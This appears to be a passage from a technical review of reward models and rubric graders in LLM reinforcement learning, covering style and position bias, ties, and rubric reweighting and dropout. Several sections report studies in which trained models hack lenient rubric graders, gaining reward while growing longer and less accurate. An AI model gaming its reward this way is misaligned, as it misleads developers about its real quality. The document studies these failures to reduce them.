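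In one example, the scalar model URM gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". Adding a closing clause to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. The clause raised the score 19 times as much as the factual error lowered it. A rule such as "consider only accuracy" would have to shift the margin by more than 0.18 to put the correct sentence first.

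RM-Bench includes no written rule, so by itself it measures the default preference that a rule has to overcome. But Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA ran it on scorers with and without a written principle. The table compares hard cases with easy ones, where the correct answer has the more attractive style. A scorer that ignored style would do equally well on both.

| Scorer | Principle supplied | Easy | Hard | Drop |
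|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (scalar) | None | 92.5% | 43.1% | 49.4 |
| NVIDIA's Bradley–Terry model | None | 89.2% | 64.2% | 25.0 |
| Nemotron-Super-49B (generative judge) | None | 91.2% | 71.2% | 20.0 |
| One-token scorer trained on one principle | "Helpfulness" | 85.3% | 72.2% | 13.1 |
| One-token scorer trained on many principles | "Accuracy of information" | 85.3% | 79.6% | 5.7 |
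| RewardAnything (generative judge) | Correctness before style | 85.6% | 81.5% | 4.1 |

Writing out a judgement doesn't protect a model from style, since the 49-billion-parameter judge drops by 20 points. The two scorers that trained on many principles and received one about correctness drop least. Training probably explains part of this, because the "helpfulness" scorer drops about half as much as the Bradley–Terry model without any principle about correctness. The table doesn't include a scalar head that reads a rule against length. The closest evidence is the experiment by Pitis and colleagues, in which scalar models without rule training often kept their default preference when a rule called for bad answers. Their remedy, training on pairs whose preferred answer reverses with the rule, should work for length too if the pairs include long answers that lose.

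A scalar head's score also doesn't show which standard produced it. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports scores for pairs of morally acceptable and unacceptable actions. With a fixed question as the prompt, INF-ORM-70B, a leading reward model, scored the acceptable action higher in only 39.4% of pairs. With a prompt that contained an instruction, it did so in 99.6%. The model could tell the actions apart, but the first set of scores reflected some other standard. A developer who trained on those scores would have learned this from the trained model's behaviour, not from the scores.

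### Order, ties and noise in generative judges

A judge that compares answers can favour one because of its position. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything judged about one pair in six correctly in only one of the two orders. Verdicts that depend on position add noise to training if the software shuffles the answers, but they create a constant bias for or against every new answer if it always puts a reference answer in the same position.

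The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and drop pairs whose verdicts differ. Based on the figures Wang and colleagues report for the two orders, RewardAnything would be right on 75.4% of the remaining pairs, compared with 71.1% when it judges each pair once in a random order. This method requires twice as many calls and discards 17% of the data.

Small details can undo this remedy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judged each pair in both orders and added the verdicts, counting an unreadable one as zero. If one verdict is unreadable, the other decides the pair alone and the order effect returns. They also tried to teach their judges consistency by doubling the reward for correct verdicts when the majority verdict was right in both orders, but this doubled every correct reward in a group, so GRPO's rescaling cancelled the bonus.

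Scoring each answer separately removes the order effect. Wang and colleagues credit this for their scorers' lead on JudgeBench, though those scorers also had larger base models than RewardAnything. But answers graded separately in whole numbers often tie.

**Ties** become more common as training succeeds, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same verdict. With eight answers per group, this happens less than 1% of the time when each answer has a 50% chance of passing, 43% of the time when the chance is 90%, and 85% of the time when it is 98%.

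A group of scores that almost ties can do more harm than one that ties. Suppose seven answers get a 4 and one gets a 5. After GRPO rescales the rewards, the last answer has a reward of +2.65, the same as if the others had got a 1. If the judge would have given that answer a 4 on another run, the model gets a full-sized update from sampling noise. Averaging several runs reduces both problems. Raychev and colleagues found that a majority vote over 5 or 16 runs made their reasoning judges modestly more accurate, but they used a single run per order in training to save compute. A log-odds score takes less compute than averaging and rarely ties.

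**Unparseable output** from the judge leaves an answer without a score, so the developer has to choose a substitute. A score of zero penalizes the answer for the judge's mistake, and if long answers cause more of these failures, it also penalizes length. Dropping the case or running the judge again is safer. Yu and colleagues' ablation showed that rewarding correct formatting while training the judge also helps. Raychev and colleagues don't report how often their judges' verdicts were unreadable, so it's hard to know how much this matters in practice.

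**Sensitivity to wording** is harder to average away. Weng and colleagues' careful paraphrases changed few verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs. But training usually repeats one wording thousands of times, so any quirk in the judge's response to that wording becomes a consistent target. Alternating between several paraphrases should help, but none of the experiments here tests that in training, although the random removal of rubric items, discussed below, rests on a similar idea.

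### A better judge can be a worse reward

Raychev and colleagues tracked a judge's effect over whole training runs. They trained small Qwen3 models to write stories using online DPO, in which the model keeps producing new pairs of stories and a judge picks the better one in each pair. Some judges answered immediately, while others reasoned first. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, called Gold, rated the stories every ten steps but never supplied rewards. Gold had been trained on Reddit votes, and the smaller judges on Gold's verdicts.

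The reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often than the immediate judges did on stories written by people, at every size, but they were usually worse as rewards. In seven of eight matched settings, the model trained with an immediate judge reached a higher peak under Gold. The average gap was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. Models trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of the run, by 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained with immediate judges. In one case the rating fell from 803 to 501, below the 542 that the same model reached with an untrained reasoning judge.

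More training of the judge didn't always help either. It raised one reasoning judge's agreement with Gold on the test pairs from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the earlier version was the better reward, so choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse one.

This result does not establish that reasoning is at fault, because the judges were also trained differently, the immediate ones by supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning ones by reinforcement learning. Gold also answers immediately and belongs to the same model family, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as the immediate judges. Another Qwen judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the points where Gold had rated each run highest, and it preferred those from the immediate judges' runs in 42 pairs, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the best stories from the immediate judge's run began with the same line, which few readers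 would consider good writing.

None of these judges received a rule or had a scalar head. A direct test would train copies of one model against a scalar head and a generative judge, give both the same rule, and have people check compliance throughout. NVIDIA used the same starting model when it compared its reasoning scorer with a Bradley–Terry model, but it reported only the results at the end of training. Developers can still apply the lesson from Raychev and colleagues by comparing candidate judges in short training runs as well as on a test set. Larger judges tended to be better rewards, even when they were larger than the model they trained.

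### When the grader credits items too easily

A rubric narrows each judgement, but the model still learns in training to exploit the items that the grader marks too generously. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific rubrics with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the grading.

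Before training, GPT-4o-mini looked usable as a grader. It agreed with the majority of the three checkers on 82.9% of medical items and wrongly credited 10.3%. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items the grader had just started to credit. All three checkers rejected 39% of these items at first and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training, shows the same difference. With the weak grader, the trained model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong grader it was still rising at the end.

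Both graders made similar mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They often credited an answer that met only one of an item's two requirements, or treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated. Splitting compound items should help with the first mistake. Shen and colleagues automate a related repair before training by splitting any item that more than two of eight sample answers satisfy. Models trained on their rubrics also improved on HealthBench-Hard and BiGGen Bench, which is better evidence than the rise in rubric reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) likewise argues for fixing a rubric's defects before training, because remedies that act during training leave them in place.

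### Qualities that the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect grader can't reward a quality that isn't in the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

| Quality | Change after training |
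|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics themselves suggest why. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depends on avoiding something or on being correct. Consider whether an extra sentence pays. If it satisfies an item of weight $w$ with probability $p$, and makes a mistake that costs $v$ with probability $q$, the expected change in reward is

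$$p\,w - q\,v$$

When no item covers the mistake, $v$ is zero and any sentence with a chance of satisfying an item is worth adding. The trained model's answers did become longer and contain more false claims, although Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation. They suggest adding penalties or updating the rubric during training, but tested neither.

The trained model satisfied more of the written rules than before, but the developer's standard was missing some rules, so this failure differs from ignoring a rule. A scalar head trained on overall preferences may cover qualities that nobody thought to list, which is one reason to combine it with a generative judge.

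### Easy items crowd out hard ones

Fixed weights also let the easy items in a rubric decide most comparisons, because most sampled answers differ in fluency or detail, while few satisfy a difficult requirement. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for first-person role play. The fixed weights ranked a polished, detailed answer highly even though it wasn't in the first person.

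Their remedy recalculates the weights for every group of answers. Let $P_k$ be the group's average score on item $k$, as a share of the maximum, with high-reward answers counting more. Leaving out a small constant, the new weight is

$$w_k' \;\propto\; w_k\,(1 - P_k)^2$$

and the weights keep the same total. If two items start with equal weights and the group scores 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other, the weaker item now carries 96% of the weight.

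The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts. Items count as hard if the original model averaged below 5 out of 10 on them, and as easy if it averaged above 8.5.

| | Original model | Fixed weights | Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on hard items | 3.24 | 5.24 | 5.71 |
| Hard items passed | – | 39.2% | 47.4% |
| Easy items passed | – | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| Answer length, relative to the original | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

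Performance improved on hard items with almost no loss on easy ones, and answers lengthened less. On six external benchmarks with three base models, the better of two Focal Reward versions beat the best fixed method in all 18 comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. Updating the weights seems essential. When Huang and colleagues calculated the weights once and froze them, the average score on the general benchmarks was 46.0, about the same as with equal fixed weights (46.1) and below the full method's 48.6.

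If a developer chose the original weights deliberately, the method undermines that choice, because an important rule loses influence whenever the model follows it and regains it only after compliance slips. An item that the grader misreads, or that no answer could satisfy, keeps gaining weight. Developers might therefore exempt rules that must always hold from the reweighting. Letting hard rules override everything else isn't obviously better, though. When Huang and colleagues tried this, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.2 across all six benchmarks, compared with 43.5 with equal weights.

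### Hiding items, stopping early and combining rewards

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit by removing a random share of its items at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining items, so their scores stay comparable. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded answers to prompts from other benchmarks. The table shows Sonnet's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model.

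| Items removed | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

With the full rubric, the medical score peaked around step 240 and then fell while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. Removing rubric items (dropout) slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the full-rubric run peaked ten points above the best dropout run's later average, so stopping in time helped more than dropout. A developer can do both, using dropout to make the timing less critical.

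Stopping training in time requires a measure that the training hasn't corrupted. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini but is still affordable for occasional checks. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write that way without seeing the rubric. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the checkers' scores peaked, whereas the training reward rose almost to the end.

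Dropout limits how much any item can matter, while Focal Reward concentrates weight on a few, so the two methods are somewhat at odds. Yang and colleagues tried another reweighting method, which favours items on which the sampled answers differ most, and it did worse than fixed weights. Focal Reward uses a different formula, so this result doesn't refute it. But Huang and colleagues report benchmark scores for finished models, so it isn't clear whether their gains would last through longer training.

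Combining rewards addresses gaps that neither method can fill alone. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that scores on some aspects of a rubric fall steadily while the total rises. They rank answers separately within each aspect, so that an aspect with many items can't dominate, and use an overall preference signal to recover aspects missing from the rubric. In chat, science and medicine, the recovery method generally produced better answers than a single reward or a simple combination of rewards. Mu and colleagues' experiments with refusals showed that a simple sum can still work if the developer sets the weights carefully.
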